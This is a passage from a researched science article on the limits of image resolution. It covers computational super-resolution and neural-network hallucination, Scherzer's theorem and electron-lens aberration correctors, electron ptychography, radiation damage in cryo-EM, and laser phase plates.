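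The analysis also relied on a large correction. In one example, the uncorrected estimate for a 50-nanometre strand was 88 nanometres, and a correction calculated from simulated images reduced it to 50. The team also excluded deformed images by hand. Both steps are reasonable for a known test strand, but they would be harder to justify for an unknown structure in a cell.

Adaptive measurement needs less prior knowledge. In *Adaptive Information Mining* (Choi, Menart and colleagues, 2026), a simulated instrument starts with an ordinary image, estimates where the sources are, and reshapes the light so that the next exposure improves that estimate as much as possible. For three points with brightnesses in the ratio 1:5:20, five exposures totalling 14,000 photons brought the errors two to three times closer to the quantum limit than an ordinary image would. When the program was set to prioritize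 the separation of two points, the improvement was about fivefold. With unequal brightnesses, however, the quantum limit on the error itself grows without bound as the points meet.

### Detail from assumptions

*Super-resolution by means of Beurling minimal extrapolation* (2016) points out that the frequencies missing from an image could, in principle, have any values. A program can therefore only choose between them by using prior knowledge. One common assumption is that the object consists of scattered bright points on a dark background.

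*Single-frame super-resolution via Sparse Point Optimization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats every pixel as a possible emitter with zero or positive brightness, and searches for the pattern that, once blurred, best matches the image. On a calibration slide, whose true pattern is known, the program separated lines 30 nanometres apart, using a microscope that otherwise resolved 150 nanometres. At that setting, continuous lines began to break up into dots, and background light produced false structures unless another program removed it first. In a cell, the program showed two peaks 27 nanometres apart inside a mitochondrion. The comparison image came from structured illumination, which resolved only 120 nanometres on the slide, so it could not confirm that the gap was real.

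A neural network learns its assumptions from examples. Developers train it on pairs of images, one degraded and one sharp, until it can predict the sharp version from the degraded one. *QUTCC* (2025) cites a network that restored fluorescence images taken with 60 times fewer photons. With that few photons, shot noise is about eight times larger relative to the signal, and the network compensates using what it has learned about how cells usually look.

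Suppose a blurred line in an image could be either one filament or two very close together, and 95 percent of such lines in the training images were single. A network trained to make as few errors as possible will always draw one filament. On similar cells it will be right 95 percent of the time. In a diseased cell where half the lines are double, it will be wrong half the time, but its images will look just as sharp. A better network wouldn't help, because one filament and two give the same image data.

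A network can seem to beat the limit set by Fisher information because that limit applies to unbiased estimates, and a network's estimates can be biased towards what is common. This bias can make its errors smaller on familiar objects but larger on unusual ones.

### Measuring invented detail

Researchers call invented detail "hallucination", the word they also use for false statements by language models. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) reports that some neural networks in a 2020 competition to reconstruct brain scans from incomplete measurements added false brain structures. Li and Rosellon-Inclan (2025), in *CHEM*, found that when a U-Net, a common type of network, sharpened astronomical images, it added plausible features that were absent from the true images.

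A score averaged over a whole image can easily miss such errors, because a false spot 10 pixels wide covers only 0.01 percent of a million-pixel image. The 2026 method therefore compares the restored image with a reference image in small patches. Li and Rosellon-Inclan split the image into features of different sizes and positions, and estimate how much of each feature the network probably invented.

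Tests include a reference image, but a biologist imaging a new specimen has none, so some recent networks give a range for each pixel instead of a single value. In *QUTCC*, the network runs twice to estimate the lower and upper ends of the range. The developers then use images with known answers to adjust the ranges until the ranges contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent.

This rate is an average over many pixels, so in a million-pixel image, 90 percent coverage allows 100,000 pixels to fall outside their ranges, and these could all lie in one false structure. The rate also holds only for specimens similar to those used for the adjustment. To check a surprising feature in an unfamiliar specimen, a biologist has to collect more light or image it with a method that resolves detail of that size.

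## Scherzer's theorem and the correction of electron lenses

Abbe's formula allows finer detail at shorter wavelengths, but glass absorbs most light below about 350 nanometres. Electrons can have much shorter wavelengths. In the 1920s the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed that every moving particle behaves as a wave, with a wavelength equal to Planck's constant divided by the particle's momentum. An electron accelerated through 200,000 volts has a wavelength of 2.5 picometres (thousandths of a nanometre), 200,000 times shorter than that of green light. Neighbouring atoms in a solid are typically 150 to 300 picometres apart. An electron microscope with lenses as good as those for light would therefore resolve details much smaller than an atom, but for most of the twentieth century the best electron microscopes could barely separate atoms.

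### The first electron microscopes

The engineers who built the first electron microscope didn't know about de Broglie's waves. Hans Busch, a physicist in Jena, had calculated that the magnetic field of a short coil focuses electrons as a convex glass lens focuses light. He had only old measurements that fitted the theory badly, which may be why he never tried to form an image with a coil. Ernst Ruska, a student in Berlin, formed one in 1929, while working in Max Knoll's group on tubes for recording fast electrical surges. In April 1931 Ruska built the first electron microscope by putting a second coil behind the first to magnify the image again. It magnified 17 times, and the beam this required was strong enough to burn even metal grids to cinders.

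Ruska (1987), in *The Development of the Electron Microscope and of Electron Microscopy*, recalls that he and Knoll had simply hoped electrons were extremely small. When he heard that electrons behave as waves, he was disappointed that a wavelength would again limit resolution, until he calculated that it was about 100,000 times shorter than that of light. In 1932 he and Knoll put the wavelength for 75,000 volts, 4.3 picometres, into Abbe's formula for straight illumination. Their lens accepted a cone with a half-angle of only 0.02 radians, or about one degree, so the formula gave a resolution of 4.3/0.02, or about 220 picometres. Most experts considered this unrealistic, but microscopes reached that resolution 40 years later.

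### Why resolution stayed near a hundred wavelengths

A light microscope's lens accepts a cone with a half-angle of more than 60 degrees. Electron lenses can't use such a wide cone because of spherical aberration, an error in which outer rays focus closer to the lens than central ones. Each point of the object then becomes a disc in the image. Datta, Kobri M. and Mahato (2026), in *Fundamentals and applications of aberration corrected high resolution transmission electron microscopy*, give the radius of the disc, at the best focus, as

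¼ *C*ₛ α³,

where α is the half-angle of the cone and *C*ₛ, a length, measures how bad the lens is. Diffraction adds a blur of 0.61λ/α, which shrinks as the cone widens. For a good lens with *C*ₛ of 1.2 millimetres at 200,000 volts, a half-angle of 0.008 radians gives 0.15 nanometres of aberration and 0.19 of diffraction. Doubling the angle halves the diffraction to about 0.1 nanometres but raises the aberration to 1.2.

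At the best compromise the two blurs are about equal, which makes the resolution proportional to *C*ₛ^(1/4) λ^(3/4). A full wave calculation, using the focus setting that the physicist Otto Scherzer recommended in 1949, gives

*d* ≈ 0.66 *C*ₛ^(1/4) λ^(3/4).

With *C*ₛ at 1.2 × 10⁻³ metres and λ at 2.5 × 10⁻¹² metres, the two factors are 0.186 and 1.99 × 10⁻⁹, so *d* is about 0.24 nanometres. That is nearly a hundred electron wavelengths, whereas a good light microscope can resolve details smaller than half a wavelength of light.

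A higher voltage shortens the wavelength, but the gain is small. Going from 200,000 to a million volts would improve the resolution by a factor of 2.2 if the lens stayed equally good. In most materials, electrons also start to knock atoms out of place somewhere between 100,000 and 300,000 volts. Improving the lens was even less promising, because resolution depends on the fourth root of the aberration. In *A New Microscopic Principle* (1948), the physicist Dennis Gabor pointed out that a tenfold improvement in resolution required reducing the aberration ten-thousandfold, "a practically hopeless task".

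### What Scherzer proved

Designers of light microscopes had solved the same problem by combining a converging lens with a diverging one whose error has the opposite sign. In 1936 Scherzer proved that this is impossible with ordinary electron lenses, because their spherical aberration always has the same sign, so a second lens can only add to the error. He proved the same for chromatic aberration, which occurs because electrons of different energies focus at different distances.

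Rose and Wan (2005), in *Aberration Correction in Electron Microscopy*, state the theorem for lenses that are round (symmetric about the axis) and static (with constant fields), and that have no electric charge in the path of the beam. Electrons must also pass through without turning back, which excludes mirrors. *Imaging at the mesoscale (LEEM, PEEM)* (2018) adds the conditions that the lens must form a real image, one where the electrons actually come together, and that the electric potential must not jump suddenly.

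Unlike a lens grinder, who can reshape the edge of a glass lens without touching its middle, the designer of a round electron lens cannot change the outer field independently. In empty space, a static field obeys Laplace's equation, which ties its value at each point to the values around it. The field along the axis of a round lens therefore determines the field everywhere else, and the outer zones always focus too strongly.

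For a magnetic lens, a short calculation shows why the sign can't change. Let *b*(*z*) be the field on the axis at position *z*, multiplied by the electron's charge and divided by twice its momentum. Let *h*(*z*) be the distance from the axis of a ray that starts on the axis at the object. Near the axis, the ray obeys *h*″ = −*b*²*h*, as *Quantum mechanics of round magnetic electron lenses* (2020) derives, where each prime means a rate of change along the axis. Adding up the error along the whole ray gives

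*C*ₛ = ½ ∫ [*b*⁴*h*⁴ + (*b*′*h*² + 2*bhh*′)² + *b*²*h*²*h*′²] d*z*.

Every term in the brackets is a square, so *C*ₛ is positive for any field that focuses. Integration by parts puts the formula into this form but leaves extra terms at the two ends of the ray. These terms vanish because the ray is on the axis at both the object and the image, so the proof depends on the image being real.

### The exceptions of 1947

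Scherzer's theorem sets a limit that holds only under certain assumptions, and Scherzer treated it that way. In 1947 he published a list of ways to get around it, each dropping one of the assumptions. The Microscopy Society of America's *Otto Scherzer* describes four of them.

| Condition | Way out | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The lens is round | Add magnets or electrodes with several poles | Sharper images from 1997 |
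| Electrons don't turn back | Combine the lens with an electron mirror | A working demonstration in 1997 |
| The beam's path contains no charge | Put a charged foil in the beam | Scherzer was still studying this in 1980 |
| The fields are constant | Use a lens with a rapidly varying field | Correction with laser pulses in 2025 |

A recent method uses laser pulses as the varying field. Chirita Mihaila, Koutenský and colleagues (2025), in *Light-based electron aberration corrector*, sent electrons through a ring-shaped laser beam with a dark centre, like the one in a STED microscope. Bright light pushes electrons away, so the ring pushes those near its centre inwards and acts as a converging lens. The focusing weakens towards the brightest part of the ring, so the outer electrons are focused too weakly, whereas a magnetic lens focuses them too strongly. The ring removed at least 70 percent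 of the spherical aberration, and all of it at the best setting.

The test object was a pattern of light, and the method hasn't yet produced a sharper microscope. The experiment used pulses of light and electrons. An ordinary continuous electron beam would need kilowatts of laser power stored between mirrors, and the light would have to stay in place to within a fraction of a nanometre.

### Correctors that worked but didn't help

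Scherzer preferred to give up roundness. He designed an early non-round device, a small multipole element, that improved microscopes considerably by cancelling astigmatism. Astigmatism occurs when slight imperfections in a lens make it focus differently in different directions, and in the late 1940s it limited resolution more than spherical aberration did.

Correcting spherical aberration took much longer. From 1948 Robert Seeliger spent about five years building and testing Scherzer's corrector, whose parts he aligned with adjustment screws. It produced the negative aberration Scherzer had predicted, but the images were no sharper because vibration and stray fields blurred them more than the lens did. In 1956 Gottfried Möllenstedt showed that the device worked by widening the cone of electrons until spherical aberration outweighed every other error. Switching on the corrector then improved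 the resolution about sevenfold, but only back towards what the microscope could do with a normal, narrow cone.

Later attempts ended in much the same way. In 1964 J. H. M. Deltrap cancelled the aberration of a lens that focuses electrons to a fine spot, but this did not improve the resolution. Albert Crewe and Vernon Beck in Chicago worked on a corrector for six years from 1972 but never found settings that improved the image. Scherzer's own group in Darmstadt was the first to correct spherical and chromatic aberration together, but its project ended when he died in 1982.

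Harald Rose, a former student of Scherzer's who designed several correctors, gives in *The Long-Lasting Struggle to Achieve Atomic-Resolution Microscopy* (Rose, 2013) the main reasons early attempts at correction failed. The microscopes were too unstable, and the experimenters had underestimated interference from the surroundings and couldn't measure the alignment precisely enough. A corrector adds errors, and the operator must measure and remove them before the microscope drifts out of adjustment. By the 1980s, funding agencies around the world were refusing to pay for more attempts. Scherzer had complained at a conference in 1978 that "resolution is clearly limited by the unavailability of the necessary funds", as Rose (2009) recounts in *In Remembrance of Otto Scherzer*.

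Money was only part of the problem. Silcox, in *The Emergence of Aberration Correctors for Electron Lenses*, recalls that a leading commercial microscope of 1961 resolved 1.5 nanometres. That was three times coarser than the limit of about 0.5 nanometres that Gabor had given for spherical aberration, so even a perfect corrector would have made little difference. Silcox also thinks that correctors couldn't succeed until designers had computers to simulate electron paths, machine the parts accurately and control the lens currents. More funding in the 1950s couldn't have solved either problem. By the late 1970s it might have helped, since the Darmstadt group was already working on stability when its project ended.

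### The correctors of the 1990s

In 1990 Rose published a simpler design with two sextupoles, each a ring of six magnetic poles that alternate between north and south. A sextupole pushes electrons outwards in three directions and inwards in the three directions between them, which distorts a round beam into a triangle. Two round lenses then turn the beam upside down before it enters the second sextupole, so the second distortion cancels the first.

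A smaller effect remains because the force of a sextupole grows with distance from the axis. An electron already moving outwards is pushed harder, and one moving inwards is pushed less. The net push is outward in every direction and proportional to the cube of the distance from the axis. Spherical aberration pulls outer electrons inwards, also in proportion to the cube of that distance, so the operator can adjust the current in the sextupoles until the two effects cancel.

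In 1991, Rose, Maximilian Haider and Knut Urban persuaded the Volkswagen Foundation to pay for the corrector. In July 1997 it improved the resolution of a 200,000-volt microscope from 0.24 to about 0.12 nanometres, and they imaged the atoms in gallium arsenide. They published the results in 1998, 62 years after the theorem.

In Cambridge, Ondrej Krivanek improved Deltrap's design for scanning microscopes, which move a focused spot of electrons across the specimen. The design uses octopoles, rings of eight poles whose force grows as the cube of the distance from the axis. An octopole pushes electrons outwards in some directions and inwards in others, so four-pole magnets first squeeze the beam almost into a line along one of the outward directions. The corrector repeats this at right angles, and a further octopole removes the remaining distortion. In 1998 the corrector gave the first real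 improvement in the resolution of a scanning microscope, and by 2002 Krivanek and two colleagues had reached less than 0.1 nanometres.

Once correctors worked, funding became easier to get. In 2003 the US Department of Energy approved TEAM, a project to build a microscope with a resolution of 0.05 nanometres. The project reached that resolution in 2009 with an improved sextupole corrector, after engineers had made the basic microscope stable enough to record details of about 0.04 nanometres.

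| Microscope | Wavelength | Resolution | Resolution in wavelengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial instrument, 1961 | 3.7 pm | 1.5 nm | about 400 |
| Rose's group, uncorrected | 2.5 pm | 0.24 nm | about 100 |
| Rose's group, corrected, 1997 | 2.5 pm | 0.12 nm | about 50 |
| TEAM, 2009 | 2.0 pm | 0.05 nm | about 25 |

Removing spherical aberration exposed other limits. According to Rose and Wan, chromatic aberration limited the resolution of the first corrected microscopes to about 0.12 nanometres, and a filter that narrowed the range of electron energies improved it to about 0.07. Heat in metal parts near the beam also blurs the image, because it makes the electrons in the metal move at random and produce small, fluctuating magnetic fields. *A Laser Phase Plate for Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2024), which describes the development of another device, traces a loss of resolution to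 such fields in a 2-millimetre hole through which the beam passed. Widening the hole to 8 millimetres almost eliminated the loss.

### Holography and ptychography

Gabor sought to remove the lens's errors from the image afterwards, without changing the lens. This can work because spherical aberration scrambles the electron wave without destroying the information in it. Datta and colleagues explain that vibration and the spread of electron energies do destroy information. Unscrambling the wave requires knowing both its strength and its phase (where it is in its cycle) at each point, but detectors record only strength.

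Gabor proposed a method he called holography, in which the wave from the specimen would interfere with an undisturbed reference wave, so that the pattern would record the phase as well. An optical instrument could then rebuild the wave in visible light and correct it. In an article for Scherzer's sixtieth birthday, Gabor wrote that "holography owes its birth to Professor O. Scherzer", because the 1936 proof had made him look for a way around the problem. Electron microscopes of the 1940s weren't good enough for the method, but it worked well with light and won Gabor the 1971 Nobel Prize in Physics.

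Ptychography recovers the phase without a separate reference wave. The microscope sends a small beam through one patch of the specimen, records how the electrons spread out on the other side, then shifts the beam by less than its width and repeats the measurement. Each part of the specimen therefore contributes to several of these diffraction patterns. A computer starts with a guess at the specimen and the beam, predicts the patterns, and adjusts the guess until the predictions match all the measurements. Because the computer also works out the shape of the beam, it can allow for the aberrations of the lens that formed it.

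In ptychography, the lens no longer sets the resolution directly. Electrons that scatter steeply from fine details would miss the lens of an ordinary microscope, but in ptychography they only have to reach the detector. The detector records the finest frequencies and the overlaps between patches provide their phases, so ptychography doesn't require guessing these frequencies, as deconvolution does.

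Walter Hoppe developed the principle in the late 1960s, and Clark and Nellist (2025) found a hint of it in a 1956 paper. The method became widely useful for electrons only once detectors became faster and more sensitive. In 2018 a group at Cornell University used it on a sheet of material a few atoms thick and reached 0.039 nanometres, two and a half times finer than the diffraction limit of their lens.

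That microscope had an aberration corrector. In *Achieving sub-0.5-angstrom–resolution ptychography in an uncorrected electron microscope*, Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) nearly matched its resolution without one, reaching 0.044 nanometres with a widely available commercial instrument. Earlier ptychography on uncorrected scanning microscopes had reached only 0.1 to 0.5 nanometres. The lens still had the aberration that Scherzer had proved unavoidable, and the team found that some aberrations shape the beam so that it makes better use of each electron. They concluded that expensive correctors are no longer necessary for this resolution. But their specimens were twisted two-dimensional materials, and thicker specimens are harder to image.

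### When the atoms themselves are blurred

In a thick specimen, an electron scatters several times, so the pattern it leaves is no longer simply related to the structure. To account for this, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Electron ptychography achieves atomic-resolution limits set by lattice vibrations*, modelled the specimen as a stack of thin slices and calculated how the beam changes from one to the next. Using 42 slices for a crystal of praseodymium scandate 21 nanometres thick, they clearly separated pairs of praseodymium atoms 59 picometres apart.

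They then asked what was causing the remaining blur. Atoms in a solid vibrate, and during an exposure each one smears into a small cloud. The praseodymium atoms in the image were blurred by 28 picometres in total, and X-ray measurements showed that vibration at room temperature accounts for 23. Independent blurs add as squares, so the microscope and the calculation contributed

√(28² − 23²) ≈ 16 picometres.

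The vibration of the atoms therefore blurred the image more than the instrument did. The instrument's own blur was 16 picometres, or about eight wavelengths. The atoms could be located much more precisely than this, since repeated measurements of the distance between praseodymium atoms varied by only 0.7 picometres.

An instrument this sharp can measure atomic vibrations. Zhang, Ahammed and colleagues (2025), in *Atom-by-atom Imaging of Moiré Phasons using Electron Ptychography*, studied two atom-thin layers of tungsten diselenide, stacked with a slight twist between them. Theory predicts that the layers slide against each other in slow vibrations, which are strongest where the atoms line up badly. The team saw a dip in brightness between atoms that appeared only 14.7 picometres apart, though the finest stripes in their images measured just under 29 picometres.

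They found from the width of each atom that tungsten atoms vibrated by an average of 6.8 picometres in the badly aligned regions and 6.0 elsewhere. Their simulation gave the same pattern but a much smaller difference, 5.6 against 5.5. The images are good evidence of where the vibration is strongest, but less reliable evidence of how much stronger it is there.

Cooling the specimen reduces the vibration. Simulations in *Multislice Hollow Ptychography for Simultaneous Atomic-Layer-Resolved 3D Structural Imaging and Spectroscopy* (2025) produced sharper images of atoms at the temperatures of liquid nitrogen and liquid helium. But the cooling equipment makes the specimen drift and shake. *Helium-Cooled Cryogenic STEM Imaging and Ptychography for Atomic-Scale Study of Low-Temperature Phases* (2026) reports atomic resolution at 20 degrees above absolute zero, using fast scans and software that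 corrected the recorded beam positions. Quantum mechanics requires atoms to keep moving slightly even at absolute zero, so neither cooling nor any change to the microscope can remove all of the blur from vibration.

Thickness remains a more practical constraint. Most ptychography of dense solids needs specimens thinner than about 20 nanometres, and cutting a material that thin can change its structure. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging thick objects with deep-sub-angstrom resolution and deep-sub-picometer precision*, filtered out electrons that had lost energy in the specimen and used computation to account for changes in the beam's aberrations during the scan. They recorded detail down to 18 picometres in silicon 85 nanometres thick. Silicon can withstand the electron dose these images require, but biological molecules break apart long before a microscope can collect enough electrons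 to show their individual atoms.

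## Radiation damage and cryo-electron microscopy

By the early 1970s electron microscopes had reached the resolution of 2.2 ångströms that Ruska and Knoll had calculated in 1932. An ångström is 0.1 nanometres, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart. But nobody got below 10 ångströms with separate, uncrystallized protein particles until 1997. Better lenses would not have helped much, because the electrons that form the image also break the protein's chemical bonds.

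### Cinders and brick walls

In a Berlin café in 1928, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that Gabor build an electron microscope. Gabor saw no use for one, because everything under the beam "would burn to a cinder", according to Invention & Technology's *Making The Invisible Visible*. Ladislaus Marton, who took some of the first electron micrographs of biological specimens, later gave the optimists' reply: "Let it burn, but let us look at the cinder."

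In 1934 Marton proposed three remedies: cool the specimen, soak it in something that made it tougher, or soak it in something that would preserve the specimen's shape after the specimen was destroyed. The metal foil he used for cooling scattered too many electrons, so he stained specimens with osmium instead. He also noticed that a very thin specimen hardly heats up, because most electrons pass through without losing energy. Thin specimens largely solved the heating problem but did not protect chemical bonds.

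Gabor (1948) wrote in *The Electron Microscope* that the lenses had brought progress to "something like a brick wall" at about 8 ångströms, and devoted a chapter to what lay beyond it. To show detail ten times finer, a microscope has to divide the same area into 100 times as many picture elements. Each element needs as many electrons as before, so the specimen receives 100 times the dose. Gabor feared that this would destroy organic molecules, though he thought chemists might reconstruct them from the charred remains, as palaeontologists reconstruct animals from bones. He expected metals to survive, but predicted a second, much harder limit at about 0.5 ångströms because there would be no finer detail to see.

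De Broglie was even more pessimistic. In 1946 he argued that nobody would ever see the atoms in a crystal, because the first electron used to locate an atom accurately would knock it out of place. But by the uncertainty principle, locating a silicon atom to within 0.5 ångströms gives it about a hundredth of an electronvolt of energy, and dislodging it takes more than ten. Microscopists have since imaged many crystals atom by atom, though Gabor was right to worry about organic molecules.

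### How much a protein can take

Electrons that scatter without losing energy carry information about the specimen, while those that lose energy leave it in the specimen, where it breaks bonds. Gabor calculated that when electrons accelerated through 100,000 volts scatter off hydrogen, 95 percent of them lose energy, 21.7 electronvolts on average. Breaking a bond between carbon and hydrogen takes a little over four. A smaller share of electrons lose energy when they scatter off carbon and the other heavier atoms in a protein, but damaging collisions still outnumber useful ones.

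Patwardhan, Henderson and Russo (2025), in *Extending the reach of single-particle cryoEM*, put the usual dose for a frozen protein at about 60 million grays, or joules per kilogram. About five grays can kill a person. One electron per square ångström delivers about 3 million grays, so the usual dose is about 20 electrons per square ångström. The first electron per square ångström breaks acid groups off many of the protein's side chains, and a thirtieth of that dose or less damages metal atoms in the protein.

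The molecule also becomes more disordered as the dose rises, which blurs the finest detail first. Microscopists describe blur by a number *B*, in square ångströms, which reduces the strength of detail of size *d* by the factor

e^(−*B*/4*d*²).

At 300,000 volts, each electron per square ångström adds about 5 to *B*.

| Electrons per Å² so far | 10 Å detail remaining | 3 Å detail remaining | 2 Å detail remaining |
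|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 87% | 73% |
| 5 | 94% | 50% | 21% |
| 20 | 78% | 6% | 0.2% |

The tolerable dose therefore depends on what the biologist wants to see. The overall shape of a protein survives 20 electrons per square ångström quite well, but most of the atomic detail disappears after the first few.

Even 20 electrons per square ångström make a very noisy picture. In a pixel one ångström wide, the camera counts 20 electrons on average, and shot noise makes the count vary by √20, or about 4.5. Proteins and the ice around them are made of similar light atoms, so the protein changes the count by only a few percent. If the contrast is 5 percent, the difference between protein and ice is one electron, less than a quarter of the noise. Making the difference five times the noise would take 10,000 electrons per square ångström, 500 times the usual dose.

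### Freezing and averaging

Biologists got around this limit by spreading the dose over many copies of the same molecule. Adding *N* images multiplies the signal by *N* but the noise by only √*N*, so 500 images with 20 electrons per pixel give the same contrast as one image with 10,000. Gabor knew that averaging worked for X-rays. Crystallographers' sharp maps of atoms in salt combined the beams from millions of identical units, and he remarked that atoms show sharp features only in such numbers.

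Molecules in a crystal line up, but separate molecules lie in different positions and face different ways. From the 1970s, Joachim Frank developed statistical methods for aligning and averaging thousands of noisy images of them. A computer estimates the direction from which each image shows the molecule, then combines the images into a three-dimensional map.

The molecules also had to survive the microscope's vacuum, in which liquid water evaporates at once. Biologists had dried or stained their specimens, which distorted them, and ordinary freezing forms ice crystals, which can also damage them. Sunil recounts in *Making the Electron Microscope* that in the early 1980s Jacques Dubochet and colleagues in Heidelberg cooled water so fast that it solidified as a glass. The glassy ice holds the molecules in their natural shape and keeps them from drifting. The cold also slows radiation damage.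 In one comparison, ribosome crystals were about 1,000 times more sensitive to radiation at room temperature than at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, though the factor may differ for other specimens. Marton's first suggestion had been good, but making it work well took almost fifty years. The combination of freezing and averaging is now the main form of cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM.

Averaging leaves the damage to each molecule unchanged. It removes the assumption that all the information must come from one specimen, but it requires many nearly identical copies.

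### Henderson's estimate and the long wait

In 1995 Richard Henderson, at the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, estimated what electron microscopy could achieve if radiation damage were the main limit. Patwardhan and colleagues, who include Henderson, cite that paper and three later ones for an estimate of around 1,000 images to reach 3 ångströms. The calculations assume identical, rigid molecules, perfect lenses and perfect detectors. (The 500 images in the simple calculation above come close partly by luck, since that calculation ignores both the fading of fine detail and the need for views from many directions.)

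Real microscopes needed far more images because damage was only one source of blur. If *B* stands for the blur from all sources, the number of images needed to reach resolution *d* grows as e^(*B*/2*d*²). The theoretical value of *B* is 20 to 30. In 2003, Rosenthal and Henderson measured about 1,000 for a large enzyme complex.

| Overall *B* | Extra images needed to go from 4 Å to 3 Å |
|---|---|
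| 25 (theory) | about 2 times as many |
| 100 | about 11 times as many |
| 1,000 (measured in 2003) | about 36 billion times as many |

With *B* at 1,000, no realistic number of images would have given atomic detail. Much of the blur came from the cameras and from movement of the specimen. Biologists recorded images on photographic film, or on electronic cameras that first turned each electron into a flash of light, which spread the signal and added noise. The beam also makes the specimen move, which blurred images taken in a single long exposure. Other scientists called people who worked with the resulting maps "blobologists".

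Direct electron detectors, which came into use around 2012, register electrons directly and are fast enough to record an exposure as a movie of many short frames. A computer can align the frames before adding them, which corrects for much of the movement. It can also give more weight to the early frames, in which the protein is least damaged. The first high-resolution structures from these detectors appeared in 2013, according to Savva, Sobhy and colleagues (2024) in *Structure of Aquifex aeolicus lumazine synthase by cryo-electron microscopy*. Henderson and Hasnain (2026), in *CryoEM in the fast lane of structural biology*, credit the detectors and better software with fulfilling many of the 1995 predictions, some 18 years late.

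Cryo-EM still falls short of the theoretical limit. At the finest detail they can sample, current detectors typically do only as well as a perfect detector would with 20 to 40 percent of the electrons. Preparing the specimen causes larger losses. Proteins collect at the surface of the thin water film before it freezes, and many unfold there. Biologists now record millions of particles automatically, and in some cases only 0.1 percent of them contribute to the final map.

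### Atomic resolution, mostly for one protein

In 2020 two groups, one in Göttingen and one in Cambridge, reached a resolution of about 1.2 ångströms, fine enough to separate neighbouring carbon atoms. Both used apoferritin, the empty form of a protein that stores iron. Apoferritin is an unusually easy target because it is rigid and has 24 identical parts arranged symmetrically, so each image of it contains 24 copies of the same structure.

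Six years later, the best results still come from apoferritin. Henderson and Hasnain count three cryo-EM structures between 1.0 and 1.2 ångströms in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, and all three are of ferritin. So are six of the eight between 1.2 and 1.4 ångströms. One of the other two is a bacterial protein that protects DNA and has 12 identical parts, according to *Comparative assessment of crystallographic and cryo‐EM models in the Protein Data Bank*. More cryo-EM structures fall between 3.0 and 3.2 ångströms than in any other range of that width. That resolution is enough to trace a protein's chain and place most side chains, but not to separate individual atoms.

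X-ray crystallography has produced 5,266 structures at resolutions between 1.0 and 1.2 ångströms. A crystal spreads the radiation dose over a very large number of molecules, so each is damaged less. In September 2026, researchers reported an X-ray structure of a small protein called rubredoxin at 0.43 ångströms, the finest resolution for any protein, according to EMBL's *Every electron counts* (2026). The structure shows electrons in the chemical bonds, and its resolution is slightly finer than the limit below which Gabor thought nature had no more detail.

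Cryo-EM has the advantage of not needing a crystal. Proteins that sit in cell membranes are hard to crystallize, and by April 2026 cryo-EM had produced 8,386 structures of them, compared with 6,170 from X-ray crystallography.

### The trouble with small proteins

A computer can average images only if it can tell which way each molecule is facing. A small protein scatters few electrons, and nobody can raise the dose to compensate. Patwardhan and colleagues fitted a formula to the best structures of each size in a public archive as of April 2024. For a molecule of mass *M* daltons (a dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom), the best resolution *R* in ångströms follows roughly

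1/*R* = 14 × ln(*M*/23,000) / *M*^(1/3).

| Mass in kilodaltons | Best resolution by the formula |
|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 Å |
| 50 | 3.4 Å |
| 100 | 2.3 Å |
| 460 | 1.8 Å |
| 5,000 | 2.3 Å |

Resolution gets worse again for very large molecules because they bend, so the copies are no longer identical. The formula predicts no resolution at 23 kilodaltons, but it describes past results and isn't a law of physics.

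About three quarters of human protein-coding genes encode proteins smaller than 50 kilodaltons, according to *Covalently constrained ‘Di-Gembodies’ enable parallel structure solutions by cryo-EM*. In 2019 a group in Beijing resolved streptavidin, a 52-kilodalton protein, to 3.2 ångströms. Biologists often attach an antibody fragment or another scaffold to smaller proteins to make them bigger.

Another approach is to search the images for a structure that is already known, called the template. Zhang, Grant and Grigorieff (2026) used this method to obtain better maps of molecules below 50 kilodaltons in *Improved cryo-EM reconstruction of sub-50 kDa complexes using 2D template matching*. Like neural networks that sharpen images, the method can invent detail. If a computer picks out the patches of pure noise that best match a template and averages them, the result is a faint copy of the template.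 The maps are therefore convincing evidence only for features that the template did not contain.

### Phase plates

Proteins absorb almost no electrons. They mainly delay the electron wave by a small phase φ, which a detector can't measure directly. If the undisturbed wave has strength 1, the wave behind the protein is about 1 + *i*φ, where *i* means that part is a quarter of a cycle out of step. Its brightness is 1 + φ². If φ is 0.03, the contrast is 0.09 percent.

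A phase plate shifts the unscattered wave by a quarter of a cycle, so that it lines up with the scattered part. The brightness is then (1 + φ)², or about 1 + 2φ, and the contrast rises to 6 percent with the same number of electrons. Without a phase plate, biologists put the microscope slightly out of focus, which creates contrast at some spatial frequencies but loses it at others. According to *Crossed laser phase plates for transmission electron microscopy* (Petrov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), imaging in focus with a phase plate would double the total signal power.

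Physicists first proposed phase plates for electrons in the 1940s, but any material in the electron beam's path collects charge, suffers damage and scatters some of the signal. For these reasons, even the most successful version, a thin carbon film, never became standard. Holger Müller's group in Berkeley uses laser light instead. Mirrors build up a continuous laser beam to about 400 gigawatts per square centimetre at its focus, enough to shift the phase of the electron wave by 88 degrees (Slaughter 2026, *Article Watch, August 2026*).

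The group tested the laser on haemoglobin (64 kilodaltons) and aldolase (157 kilodaltons) in *Laser phase plate improves structure determination of small proteins by cryo-EM* (2026). The laser improved the resolution in all six data sets, and by more for haemoglobin, the smaller protein, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Ultra Intense Laser Sharpens Electron Microscopy*. Part of the gain came from the first frames of each exposure, which contain the least damaged molecules but normally have too little contrast for the computer to correct the movement well.

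The group's best evidence is the comparison with the laser switched off. The resolution is less remarkable, since one of the haemoglobin maps made with the laser is listed in the archive at 2.86 ångströms, and the formula above gives 2.8 for a protein of that size without a phase plate. But the group still took its images out of focus, so it has not yet used the laser's main advantage.

A single laser beam also produces faint ghost images because its regular bright and dark bands diffract the electrons. Crossing two beams weakens the ghosts and improves the contrast of coarse features. The research institute Biohub has built a plate with two crossed beams, and its *Microscope Breakthrough Will Open Unprecedented View into Our Cells* shows a marked increase in contrast for apoferritin.

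### Ptychography at low dose

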